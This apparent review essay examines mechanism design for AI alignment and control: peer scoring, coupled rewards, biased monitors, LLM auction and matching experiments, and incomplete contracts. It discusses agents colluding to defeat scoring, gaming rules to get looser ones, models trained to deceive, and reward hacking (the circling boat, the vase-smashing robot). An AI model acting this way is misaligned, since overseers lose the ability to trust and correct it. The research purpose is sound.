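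However, a designer cannot secure every plan. Suppose an agent learns whether a change to a program is safe or risky, and the designer wants it to review only the risky changes. The designer can see whether the agent reviews a change, but never learns whether the change is risky. Skipping the review is worth 1 to the agent when the change is safe and 4 when it is risky, because risky changes take longer to review. A reward of 4 or more for reviewing gets the risky changes reviewed, but then the agent reviews the safe ones too. A smaller reward leaves the risky ones unreviewed. If the two values were swapped, any reward between 1 and 4 would work.

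Bergemann and colleagues turn this into a general test. Rewards that depend only on reports and actions can get an agent of known type to follow a plan only if the agent would not gain overall by swapping the prescribed actions among the situations it might face. In the example, the agent loses 1 by swapping when the change is safe and gains 4 when it is risky, so the plan fails the test. A similar condition rules out gains from swapping reports among types. A designer who can later check how risky each change was can remove the problem by making the reward depend on that risk.

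### Scoring agents against each other

Often nobody can check the facts, even afterwards. With several agents, the designer may be able to use what each knows about the others. The paper's two-agent example fits a case where two agents each test a software release that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If it is sound, both tests come back clean. If it is faulty, exactly one test finds the fault, with each agent equally likely to find it. Both agents always want the release to go out, but the designer wants it to go out only if it is sound, meaning both tests are clean.

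An agent with a clean test is a high type, and one that has found the fault is a low type. The low type knows that the other test came back clean, so it could get the release out by hiding the fault. The high type assigns probability 2/3 to the other test being clean, because both tests are clean half the time and a given agent's test is clean three quarters of the time.

The designer scores each report by how well the beliefs that go with it predict the other agent's report. If those beliefs give the other agent's actual report a probability of p, the score is 2p minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. For a report of "clean", the sum is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, and for a report of "fault" it is 1. This gives the following scores:

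| | Other agent reports "clean" | Other agent reports "fault" |
|---|---|---|
| Report "clean" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Report "fault" | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, a high type that tells the truth expects a payoff of 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9. If it lies, it expects 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. A low type knows that the other will report "clean", so it gets 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying. Either type loses 2/9 by lying.

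The score alone would not stop the low type from lying, because getting the release out is worth 1 to it. The rules therefore subtract 1 from each agent's reward whenever the release goes out as planned, which cancels its incentive to seek a release, and they ban every action outside the plan. Only the score then influences the reports. If both agents tell the truth, the designer makes the right decision every time without testing the release.

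### Conditions for peer scoring

Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer with two or more agents can use such scores to secure any plan within the agents' abilities. The designer multiplies the scores by a number large enough to outweigh anything else an agent might gain by lying. This number is at least M/δ, where M is the most an agent could gain by lying, apart from the effect on its score, and δ is the smallest gap between two types' beliefs, measured as the sum of squared differences. In the release example, δ is 2/9, so if an agent could gain up to 10 by lying, multiplying the scores by 45 would be enough. If one type thought the other test was clean with probability 0.50 and the other type 0.51, δ would be only 0.0002, and the number would have to be 50,000.

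A designer can offer rewards this large only if they cost nothing and have no upper limit. This may be roughly true of the score a training program assigns to an answer, but it is clearly false of money. The result also assumes that an agent responds to a reward of 50,000 just as the formula predicts, although no developer can train a model on an unlimited range of rewards.

The designer doesn't need to know which type of agent it faces, but it also needs a finite list of the possible types, including what each type wants and what it believes about the other agents. It can't calculate the scores without knowing the beliefs, or cancel the preferences without knowing what they are. This is a demanding requirement for AI agents, because developers cannot directly observe their aims.

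Finally, any two types on the list must differ in their beliefs about the other agents. This may be the hardest condition to meet. If two copies of a model have the same abilities and the same beliefs about the other agents, but one has a hidden aim that the other lacks, a designer cannot tell them apart with a score based on beliefs. A designer worried about misalignment would want to find that difference. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark and suggest looking for rules that depend less on the fine detail of beliefs.

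Even when all the conditions hold, the result shows only that honesty is an equilibrium. In the release example, it is also an equilibrium for the first agent always to report "clean" and the second always to report "fault". The first agent gets 1/9 and would get −1 by switching, while the second gets 1 and would get 7/9. Nothing is ever released in this equilibrium, however sound it is. The result also doesn't rule out agents acting together. Two agents that could commit to always reporting "clean" would get 7/9 each, compared with an average of 2/3 under honesty. Bergemann and colleagues leave rules that deter collusion to future work.

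### Peer scoring with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tests a form of peer scoring on language models that doesn't require a list of the models' beliefs. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant is to give a certain answer, before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer was read scores the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. If the expert's estimate rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the score is about 1.1. If it falls from 20 to 10 per cent, the score is about −0.7. The idea is that honest, informative answers help to predict what others will say.

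Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when all the models share the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher payoff. This is a stronger guarantee than in the release example, where one agent gains from the bad equilibrium. If prior beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the pool of participants and experts is large and varied enough. Neither theorem covers collusion.

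The training experiment started with a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which was made less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. The model was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

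Weak experts often did better than strong ones. The scores' correlation with correct answers was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert relies less on what it reads because it can work out much of the answer itself, whereas an honest answer helps a weak expert a lot and a false answer badly misleads it. This is encouraging for anyone who has to supervise models cleverer than the supervisor. But the choice of expert matters, and Qiu and colleagues recommend trying out several on questions with known answers.

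The method worked well in mathematics, where average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across topics. In the humanities the correlation was close to zero, and in general knowledge it was −0.56. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still mostly scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

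In most of these tests, the deceptive models lied because their prompts told them to. One test instead used a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human ratings, and the results were similar. None of the models was trying to get a high peer score by outwitting the expert, so the results are better evidence that the scores measure honesty than that a strategic agent will choose to be honest. The tests also concerned honesty about questions such as maths problems. Getting a model to reveal its own aims is harder, because the other models' answers may not depend on those aims.

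### Coupled rewards

Peer scoring controls agents' actions through their reports. Bergemann and colleagues also describe rules that need no reports, because each agent's reward depends on what the other agent does.

Suppose a shop has two branches with the same demand, θ, and an agent at each branch orders the stock. Both agents know θ, but the designer doesn't. Agent 1 wants to order b₁ more than the demand and agent 2 wants to order b₂ more, where a negative number means ordering less than the demand. The designer's loss is the sum of the squared differences between each order and the demand. If b₁ is +1 and b₂ is −1 and the designer doesn't intervene, the loss is 1 + 1 = 2.

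The designer now adds a reward that depends only on the difference between the two orders. In equilibrium, the agents order

a₁ = θ − (η/2)(b₂ − b₁) and a₂ = θ + (η/2)(b₂ − b₁)

and the designer's loss is

L = (η²/2)(b₂ − b₁)²

The designer chooses a positive number η, and a smaller η means stronger rewards. With η = 0.1 and biases of +1 and −1, agent 1 orders θ + 0.1 and agent 2 orders θ − 0.1, so the loss falls from 2 to 0.02. With η = 0.01, it falls to 0.0002.

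If the designer knows that the biases are always equal and opposite, the reward is just a penalty for disagreement. For η = 0.1, each agent's penalty is 4.5 times the square of the difference between the orders. The penalty moves the orders towards each other, and they end up near the right order because it lies halfway between what the agents want.

If one agent is more biased than the other, the designer must fine it at a higher rate, because it has to move further. Suppose the designer knows that agent 2's bias is always three times as large as agent 1's and in the opposite direction. The formula then fines agent 1 twice the square of the difference and agent 2 seven times the square. With biases of +1 and −3, this reduces the loss from 10 to 0.08. If the designer had wrongly assumed equal and opposite biases and fined both agents 4.5 times the square, both would have ended up about one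 unit below demand, with a loss of 2.08.

So the designer doesn't need to know the demand or either agent's bias, but it must know how the two biases are related. In the paper, the possible pairs of biases lie on a known curve, along which one bias falls as the other rises. The difference between the agents' orders then shows where their biases lie on the curve, and the rewards correct for those biases. The agents must know the curve too, so that each can work out the other's bias from its own.

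Agents with biases in the same direction are not on such a curve. If both want to order 1 too much, they agree, pay no fine and leave the loss at 2. This could easily happen with two copies of the same model, or with models trained on similar data. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not lie on any curve, and they leave finding the best rewards for that case as an open problem.

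Coupled rewards avoid one weakness of peer scoring, which is that agents can settle into a bad equilibrium. With coupled rewards, the equilibrium is unique for every pair of biases on the curve and every level of demand. But coupled rewards protect the designer only against agents that decide separately. If the agents with biases of +1 and −3 could make a binding deal and compensate each other, they would centre their orders on the midpoint of their biases, one unit below demand.

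### A biased monitor

A designer may also use a weaker agent to watch a stronger one. In the paper's version, the monitor can see the stronger agent's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, but it can't do the task and doesn't know the right answer. It may also have a bias of its own. Suppose the right amount is again between 0 and 1, and the monitor would like the strong agent to exceed it by 0.1. The designer's average loss depends on how much power the monitor has:

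| Monitor's power | Loss if the strong agent is unbiased | Loss if its bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject the agent | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose which actions to allow | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the agent's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A more powerful monitor can better correct a biased agent, but it also moves agents towards the monitor's own bias, so it makes an unbiased agent worse.

Bergemann and colleagues solve this problem with a method that requires only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. The monitor reports the strong agent's bias, and the rules set rewards that exactly cancel the reported bias. The rules also allow two absurd actions, one far too high and one far too low. If the rewards cancel the strong agent's bias completely, it has no reason to take either. If the monitor understates the bias, some of it remains, and the agent takes the high action whenever the right amount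 is near the top of the range. This harms the monitor more than lying could benefit it, so it does best to report the truth, and the agent then does exactly what the designer wants.

The rules make no allowance for honest mistakes, though. If the monitor tries to be truthful but underestimates the bias by 0.05, the agent takes the absurdly high action in one case out of twenty. A designer might reasonably prefer the small losses from a biased monitor.

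### What free rewards get around

Most of mechanism design deals with payments that are limited or must be funded, and some of its best-known results show what such payments can't achieve. Without payments, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that the only strategy-proof rules are generally dictatorships. Payments make the VCG rule possible, but Green and Laffont showed in the 1970s that if participants may have any values, no strategy-proof rule that always picks the outcome with the highest total value can also guarantee that payments sum to zero. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result about the piano sale likewise depends on both sides being free to refuse the trade and no outsider adding money.

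Rewards in training avoid much of the force of these limits. They don't have to balance across models, since a program can give every model a high reward at once, and a model in training can't opt out. The limits return when agents trade for different principals, who pay with real money and can choose to trade elsewhere. The strongest results in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* therefore fit a developer training its own models better than a market in which agents from many firms meet.

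### Rules that have to change

The economist Lynne Kiesling replied to the paper on her site, Knowledge Problem. She welcomes the framework but objects that it is static, because the designer starts with fixed beliefs about the agents and chooses the rules only once. She would add feedback like that in engineers' control systems, which repeatedly compare a system's state with a target and correct the difference. She also wants the framework to specify who has the authority to change the rules when circumstances change.

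Her model is a market for electricity in which thermostats, water heaters and other devices submit bids every few minutes. When too many devices bid for power at once, the price rises and demand falls. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State, those on real-time prices saved 27 per cent on their bills and cut peak demand by 15 to 17 per cent. The market also kept demand within the limits of the local power line.

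Bergemann and colleagues agree that the static model is a limitation. They point out that a designer can treat an agent's whole course of action as a single choice, but they expect this to be hard to analyse, and the designer might also want to revise the rules in response to what agents have done. The electricity trial doesn't show how to revise rules for agents whose aims are unknown. A water heater bids as its owner set it to and doesn't fail tests on purpose, and the market operator can measure the load on the line directly. A designer who revises rules for AI agents can rely only on their past behaviour, and an agent that expects a revision has a reason to behave in whatever way will lead to looser rules.

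## Do AI agents respond to the rules as the theory assumes?

An incentive-compatible rule has the intended effect only if agents work out what is best for them and do it. People often fail at this. In experiments with Vickrey auctions, where nobody can do better than bidding what the item is worth to them, most people who get it wrong bid too much. Language models get it wrong too, but most of them bid too little. More capable models hardly ever make the mistake, although some do when the same rule is worded differently.

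### Making the honest choice obvious

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li defined obvious strategy-proofness, which is stronger than strategy-proofness and reflects how easily a participant can see that honesty is safe. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if, wherever an agent could first depart from honest play, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

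Vickrey's sealed-bid auction is strategy-proof but not obviously strategy-proof. For agent A, who values the machine hour at 10, the worst result of an honest bid is a gain of 0, while the best result of bidding 7 is getting the hour for free, a gain of 10. A can see that honesty is better only by comparing the two bids case by case, against the same rival bids each time.

An ascending clock auction removes the need for this. The price starts at zero and rises in steps, and at each step every bidder decides whether to stay or leave. The last one remaining pays the price at which its last rival left. If A leaves when the price is 6, it gains 0. If it stays and plans to leave at 10, it gains at least 0. Once the price is above 10, A still gains 0 by leaving and can't gain more by staying.

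This format might help a language model because each decision only requires comparing the price with the value, and both are in the prompt. The model doesn't have to predict what its rivals might bid.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested this in *Engineering Simplicity* with four older models, chosen because they make mistakes. Each auction had three bidders, each with a random value between $0 and $49, and every model made 150 sealed bids. In the clock auction, bidders did not learn when others dropped out. The models also played students applying to schools through deferred acceptance, in about 50 markets of four students and four schools each. They either submitted a full ranking or were asked repeatedly whether a particular school was their favourite among those left. A student who said yes got the school immediately. This step-by-step version is obviously strategy-proof only for certain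 school priorities. In these markets, every school ranked the same two students above the other two.

| Model | Sealed bid minus value, average | Clock exit price minus value, average | School pairs in the wrong order, full ranking | Wrong answers, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 | 5.8% | 16 of 194 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 | 7.6% | 0 of 179 |
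| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 | 1.0% | 0 of 188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 | 2.6% | 3 of 210 |

The clock auction brought all four models closer to honest bidding, and the two worst bidders improved most. It isn't clear how much of this is due to obviousness, because the clock also replaces an open-ended bid with a yes-or-no question. In the matching results, the table doesn't show whether the step-by-step version helped, because one error rate counts pairs of schools and the other counts answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku still gave wrong answers in 8 per cent of cases, although its prompt listed its preferences in order. In 13 of its 16 errors, it turned down its favourite school.

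The models' written plans may explain why they bid too little. The most common plan in the sealed auction was to bid just below value to keep some profit, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66 per cent of auctions with that payment rule, 68 per cent of second-price auctions, and 60 per cent of auctions where the winner pays the third-highest bid. Under that last rule, the best strategy is to bid above value. GPT-4o's bids averaged between 82 and 88 per cent of its value under all three rules, so a designer who switched between them would have changed its behaviour very little.

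### Comparison with people

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran five models through seven auction formats and compared them with people, whose bids they reconstructed from the published statistics of earlier experiments. In the second-price auction, about 92 per cent of people's mistaken bids were too high, while 81 per cent of GPT-4o's were too low. The study is not independent of *Engineering Simplicity*, because it comes from much the same group and shares three of its models.

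The next table gives the average distance between actual bids and the bids that theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. The human figure in the last column is less comparable because it comes from profits.

| | Winner pays own bid | Winner pays second-highest bid | Second-highest bid, value uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 9 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24 | 10 | 27 |
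| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 3 | 31 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 55 | 32 |

Like people, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash strayed further from theory in auctions where winners paid their own bids, and they generally did better in clock auctions. Llama 3 8B, a small model, bid badly in every format and did worse in the auction that people find easier. Experiments with people can therefore suggest which of two formats some models will handle better, but they don't predict the size or direction of the models' errors.

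GPT-5 mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost exactly as theory recommends in the first two columns. The last column covers an item that is worth the same to every bidder, such as a machine hour they all plan to resell, but whose value each can only roughly estimate. The highest bidder tends to be the one whose estimate is most inflated, so it pays too much unless it allows for this when bidding. Economists call this the winner's curse. GPT-5 mini's bids were 15 per cent off here and 30 per cent off when winners paid their own bids, though each figure rests on only 30 bids. The same problem could arise when AI agents bid for things like datasets, whose value they can't judge until they have used them.

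GPT-5 mini, a stronger model, also failed to complete any auctions in the clock format, which helped weaker models most. It output its strategy at the start instead of a response at each price, so the experimenters recorded no bids.

### The wording of the rules

A designer who can't change the format can still change how the prompt explains it. Zhu and colleagues added a short outline of what happens if a bid wins or loses, and a note that the bid doesn't set the price. This reduced the average underbid from $2.67 to $1.13. In matching, a reminder that a rejection only sends a student on to the next choice reduced wrongly ordered pairs from 4.2 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

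The models did worse when prompted to think harder about their rivals. When the prompt asked bidders what they expected the others to do, the average error rose from $3.16 to $3.93. When it asked students what the others believed about them, errors in the rankings rose from 4.2 to 9.1 per cent, and Gemma's from 2.6 to 14.3 per cent. Under a strategy-proof rule, the best move doesn't depend on what others do or believe, but the questions gave the models a reason to look for a clever one.

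The models' explanations were a poor guide to whether the advice had worked. Telling bidders in one short text that their bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, cut their average error from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans they wrote afterwards repeated the point. The reduction in error is somewhat uncertain because it falls just short of the usual standard of significance after correction for all twenty prompts in the study. Still, a designer who wants to know whether agents have taken in a rule should watch what they do under it, because their explanations might be misleading.

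Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard description of Vickrey's auction, these models' bids differed from their true values by an average of 3 cents, and the models often wrote out a proof that honest bidding is best. The experimenters then reworded the payment rule to say that each bidder's "price to win" was the highest bid by any other player, which is what a winner pays in Vickrey's auction. Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfect bids to an average error of $8.70. In 145 of its plans, it had derived the best strategy for an auction in which winners pay their own bids. With three bidders, that strategy is to bid two thirds of one's value. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from 12 cents to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models still bid correctly.

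The new wording omitted the phrase "second-highest". Claude Sonnet 5 may have been using that phrase to recognise a familiar auction, and without it picked the wrong auction. If so, its earlier proofs are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. A designer writing rules for a population of different models would have to test the exact text on each model, and again when a new one arrives.

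### When do agents report their preferences truthfully?

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five agents on each side. The prompts described the agents as job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. Every agent knew everyone else's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find a lie that would get them a better match. The researchers ran each combination of model, scenario, preferences and matching procedure 100 times.

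In one procedure, the agents negotiated for up to 30 rounds, exchanging messages, making applications, and accepting or rejecting them. When the experimenters paired agents at random in each round, at most 60 per cent of the matches in any setting were stable. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches at least 86 per cent of the time. Negotiation went better when applicants could choose whom to contact. It then almost always produced stable matches in three settings, but most of its results were still below 70 per cent.

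The experimenters then compared several rules under which applicants only submit a ranking. The simplest, random serial dictatorship, puts applicants in a random order and lets each in turn take its favourite remaining place. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance gets some applicants a better match than standard deferred acceptance does. It finds cases where an applicant displaced a rival from a place and later lost that place anyway, deletes that application, and runs the procedure again. This version is not strategy-proof, because an applicant can sometimes get a better match by submitting a false ranking.

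In top trading cycles, each applicant points to its favourite company, and each company points to the applicant it ranks highest. Suppose applicant A wants company X, which ranks applicant B highest, while B wants company Y, which ranks A highest. This forms a loop, so A gets X and B gets Y. Both pairs leave, and the remaining applicants and companies point again. An applicant has no reason to lie, because a company that points to it will keep doing so until one of them leaves.

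| Rule | Strategy-proof for applicants? | Truthful rankings, models | Truthful rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |

The human figures come from earlier experiments. The comparison is most direct for the two versions of deferred acceptance, where the models received the same instructions and preferences as the people. The models were more truthful under the strategy-proof version, as theory predicts, while people were more truthful under the version in which lying can help a participant.

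Top trading cycles doesn't fit this pattern. Gemini generally lied more often under it than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, even though lying under top trading cycles never helps. GPT-5.2 did the opposite. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the procedure may be too complicated for some models to follow. GPT-5.2 also lied more in the job market than in the school and nursery markets, although the rules and preferences were the same. So a designer can't tell how truthful a given model will be under a rule from a proof that the rule is strategy-proof.

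The models misreported their preferences most under the Boston mechanism, which finalises each acceptance immediately and so can reward applicants who rank a more attainable partner first. Those that did often got a better partner than if everyone had been truthful. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, misreporting rarely helped and often did harm. The models were therefore good at finding simple opportunities to gain by misreporting and much worse at finding complicated ones.

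### Whose interest does the agent pursue?

In all these experiments, researchers gave the agents their goals. Shah and colleagues instructed each bidder that its "top priority is to place a bid that maximizes your expected profit". The results therefore show how well a model pursues a goal it is given. A deployed agent also gets its principal's goal from a prompt, but it may have picked up preferences of its own in training.

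Some evidence suggests that models have such preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models tended to prefer technical work over real estate, and explaining a concept over giving relationship advice. They also preferred well-written prompts. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Training objectives didn't explain many of these preferences, such as a preference for leisure.

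A preference can also affect a choice that is supposed to be neutral. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to pick randomly from 100 leisure activities, ignoring any preferences. One version supplied a clock reading to a millionth of a second, which a model could easily use to randomize its choice. The model consulted the clock every time, but it still picked activities more often when it had rated them highly, with a correlation of 0.53 between rating and frequency. The model might have been choosing what it thought best for the user, but its own stated preferences usually explained the choices better.

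Other studies found much less coherence. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested eight models in six kinds of scenario, each offering points that competed with another consideration of varying strength. A coherent agent should give up the points once the other consideration is strong enough. The models' choices depended significantly on its strength in only 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, and only 15 of those 23 had a switching point within the tested range. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) found that small changes in context could substantially alter the preferences models expressed. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found no stable preferences between sooner and later rewards.

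These results may be compatible, because a model can consistently prefer one kind of work to another without consistently trading off money against time. The evidence that models have stable preferences is strongest for choices between tasks, especially since Wang and colleagues made them do the work. But penalties depend on trade-offs. A designer who suspends an agent for a day needs to know how it weighs a gain now against lost access later, and a model may not weigh them consistently.

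It is also unclear whether the preferences belong to the model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's choices depend on the persona, or character, it adopts. The study fitted a simple formula to predict two models' choices from their internal activity. Using the formula fitted to the ordinary assistant persona, the researchers could also push the choices of every other persona in a given direction. This suggests that personas share some of the internal mechanisms for valuing things, even when their preferences differ. Even so, a penalty that deters a model in its usual persona might not deter it in another.

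Even a mild preference for certain tasks could matter in a market. Suppose an agent bids for jobs on behalf of a firm that would earn 10 from a relationship-advice job and 8 from a job explaining concepts. If the model's preference for explaining adds 3 to its bid for that job, it will bid 11 for the less profitable job and 10 for the other. Vickrey's auction can't correct this, because it makes honest bidding best for an agent whatever it values, even if its values mix the firm's interest with the model's preference. An experimenter could detect the problem by swapping the firm's earnings from the two jobs. An agent that served only the firm would swap its bids, while this one would bid 13 for explaining and 8 for advice.

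### Understanding, honesty or memory

An agent may report its true value because it has worked out that honesty benefits it, or because training has made it reluctant to say anything false. Under the Boston mechanism, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often misreported when they could gain by it, which is evidence against a general reluctance to lie. Reluctance could still partly explain truthful reports under other mechanisms. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, the models told the truth 87 per cent of the time in markets where some agent could gain by lying, though they may not have found the lie that would have benefited them.

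Agents might also report truthfully because they remember the right strategy from their training data. Hoshino and colleagues noticed that agents named the matching rule and its dominant strategy although the prompt mentioned neither. Similarly, an agent trained on a textbook about auctions can give the right answer without working it out, as long as it recognises the auction.

To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs an unfamiliar rule under which the best report changes while the question stays the same. Suppose agent A, for whose principal the machine hour is worth 10, competes against two simple programs whose bids are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12. If A wins, it pays

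price = (1 − k) × highest rival bid + k × own bid

With k = 0 this is Vickrey's auction, and with k = 1 the winner pays its own bid. For a bid of b, A's expected gain is proportional to 10b² − (2 + k)b³/3, which is largest at b = 20/(2 + k). The experimenter asks A each time what the hour is worth to its principal, and treats the answer as its bid. The explanations then predict different answers:

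| What determines the answer | k = 0 | k = ½ | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the incentives | 10 | 8 | 6.67 |
| Trained honesty | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Memory of familiar auctions | 10 | 10 or 6.67 | 6.67 |
| A fixed habit of bidding low, like GPT-4o's | about 8.5 | about 8.5 | about 8.5 |

An agent that always answers 10 might be honest, or it might not see that a lower number would earn more. The experimenter can check by asking the same model, as an adviser with nothing at stake, which number would earn the most when k is ½. If it advises 8 but answers 10 as a participant, it knows that lying would earn more and tells the truth anyway. The experimenter can also ask for a bid instead of the hour's value. An honest agent that understands the rule should then bid 8, because a bid of 8 isn't a false statement.

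The results would also show whether the designer needs the payment rule to get honest answers. If an agent answers 10 whatever k is, the designer could ask it for its value without using Vickrey's price. If its answers follow the formula, the designer can rely on them only when the price is set correctly.

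## Is behaviour secured by incentives a form of alignment?

An agent that reports its true value of 10 only because Vickrey's pricing rule makes that its best report gives the designer the right outcome without caring about it. Whether this counts as alignment depends on how strictly we define the word. It could mean only that the outcome matches the designer's aim while every agent follows the rules. A stricter standard is that the outcome still matches when circumstances change in ways the designer didn't foresee. The strictest is that it still matches when an agent could gain by acting outside the rules.

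Vickrey's auction meets the least demanding standard when bidders are competent and have private values. But if a new kind of job overheats the neighbouring machines, the hour still goes to the highest bidder, because no bid reflects the damage. And if agent B finds a way to run its job without bidding, the auction gives it no reason not to do so.

### The case for governing by consequences

People with different religions and politics trade with each other and share roads without first agreeing on what matters in life. Chai explains this with the idea from institutional economics that good rules redirect self-interest instead of suppressing it. Property rights, for example, make theft less rewarding than trade without making anyone less greedy. Chai compares training on human feedback to keeping order in a city without property rights or traffic laws, where the police have to watch every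 encounter. With good laws, they could concentrate on the exceptions. Constant oversight gets harder as agents take thousands of steps on their own, and a model that learns to satisfy an evaluator may learn only to look well behaved.

The comparison probably overstates what the laws achieve. Most people wouldn't rob a neighbour even if they were sure to get away with it, and no police force could cope if everybody stole whenever they stood to gain. Human institutions have never had to rely on incentives alone, so their success doesn't show that incentives would be enough for agents without scruples.

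A designer who governs agents by consequences also doesn't need to understand how they work inside. Bergemann and colleagues point out that an auctioneer can raise money without knowing how bidders' brains produce their choices, though they see research into how models work as a complement to their approach.

Rules are also easier to inspect and amend than values. A designer can read a payment rule and replace it overnight, whereas whatever values a model has are spread over billions of parameters, and retraining may change other things. Chai therefore cares more that people can correct the rules than that the rules are right from the start. Monitors must be able to see how the system is working and detect any drift, and the system must respond when they adjust it. But a designer who can read a rule may still not be able to predict what agents will do under it. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance,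 bid perfectly in Vickrey's auction until experimenters reworded the payment rule.

### Whose aim does an auction serve?

Suppose a trading firm's agent bids £80 for the machine hour, and a clinic's agent, which needs the hour to check patients' scans, bids £50, the most the clinic can afford. The auction gives the hour to the trading firm. If the city then gives the clinic a grant, the clinic's agent may bid £100 and win, although the jobs and the rules are the same. The auction maximises willingness to pay, which depends on how much money each principal has.

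Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that an ideal market maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. The weights depend on what people owned at the start, so those who started with little count for little. A society can change the distribution an ideal market produces by first changing who owns what. Somebody therefore has to decide who gets the money before an auction can serve a worthwhile aim. Giving every user an equal budget, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, is one such decision, but it isn't obviously fair if a clinic with a thousand patients counts as one user. Some things people value, such as fair treatment, can't be fully traded.

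Chai concedes that his framework doesn't settle which values the rules should encode, and Törnberg wants humans with legitimate authority to decide what a population of agents is for. A market could fully meet the least demanding standard of alignment and still serve an aim that most people reject. A single agent that faithfully shares a bad principal's values also has this problem.

### What the rules leave out

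Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the agent will get for every action in every circumstance. Hardly any contract is complete, because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. Sometimes the parties prefer to leave a question open until they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the rewards designers give AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system scored highly by going round in circles without finishing the race.

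Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learns the job in an empty room, and when a vase later stands in its path, it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention vases would walk around it. She knows her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she might feel guilty. Lawyers would say her contract has an implied term against breaking things. A fixed rule against breaking things wouldn't be a good substitute. If the boxes hold medical supplies that injured patients urgently need, she should break the vase if she must, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would make them worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can work out what the surrounding community would expect in such cases.

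The example partly supports the case for institutions. Charges and dismissal are incentives, so a wider institution can fill the gaps in a narrow one, provided somebody judges the agent's conduct afterwards and the agent can predict the verdict. The governance graph of Pierucci and colleagues could include a general ban on needless damage. But their Oracle would then have to exercise judgement instead of comparing logs with a list, and it could only penalise damage it detected, whereas guilt works even when nobody finds out about the damage.

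The agents themselves may also change the circumstances. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which rival booking agents reserve tables they don't need, so that their users always have a choice. The restaurants' agents respond by overbooking. On a Friday night, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every agent has done its job well. Giving each agent a more accurate account of what its user wants wouldn't solve this. A fee for unused bookings might, until the agents adapt to it. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want designers to test AI systems among others that adapt to them, and to treat institutions as part of the design.

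### Paying for speed but not care

Incentives can make a problem worse even when the designer can foresee it. Suppose a firm's agent has ten hours of computing time a day to divide between writing software repairs and testing them. The firm needs both, so its benefit is the hours spent writing multiplied by the hours spent testing. An even split is best and gives a benefit of 25. The firm can count repairs but can't tell how carefully the agent has tested them.

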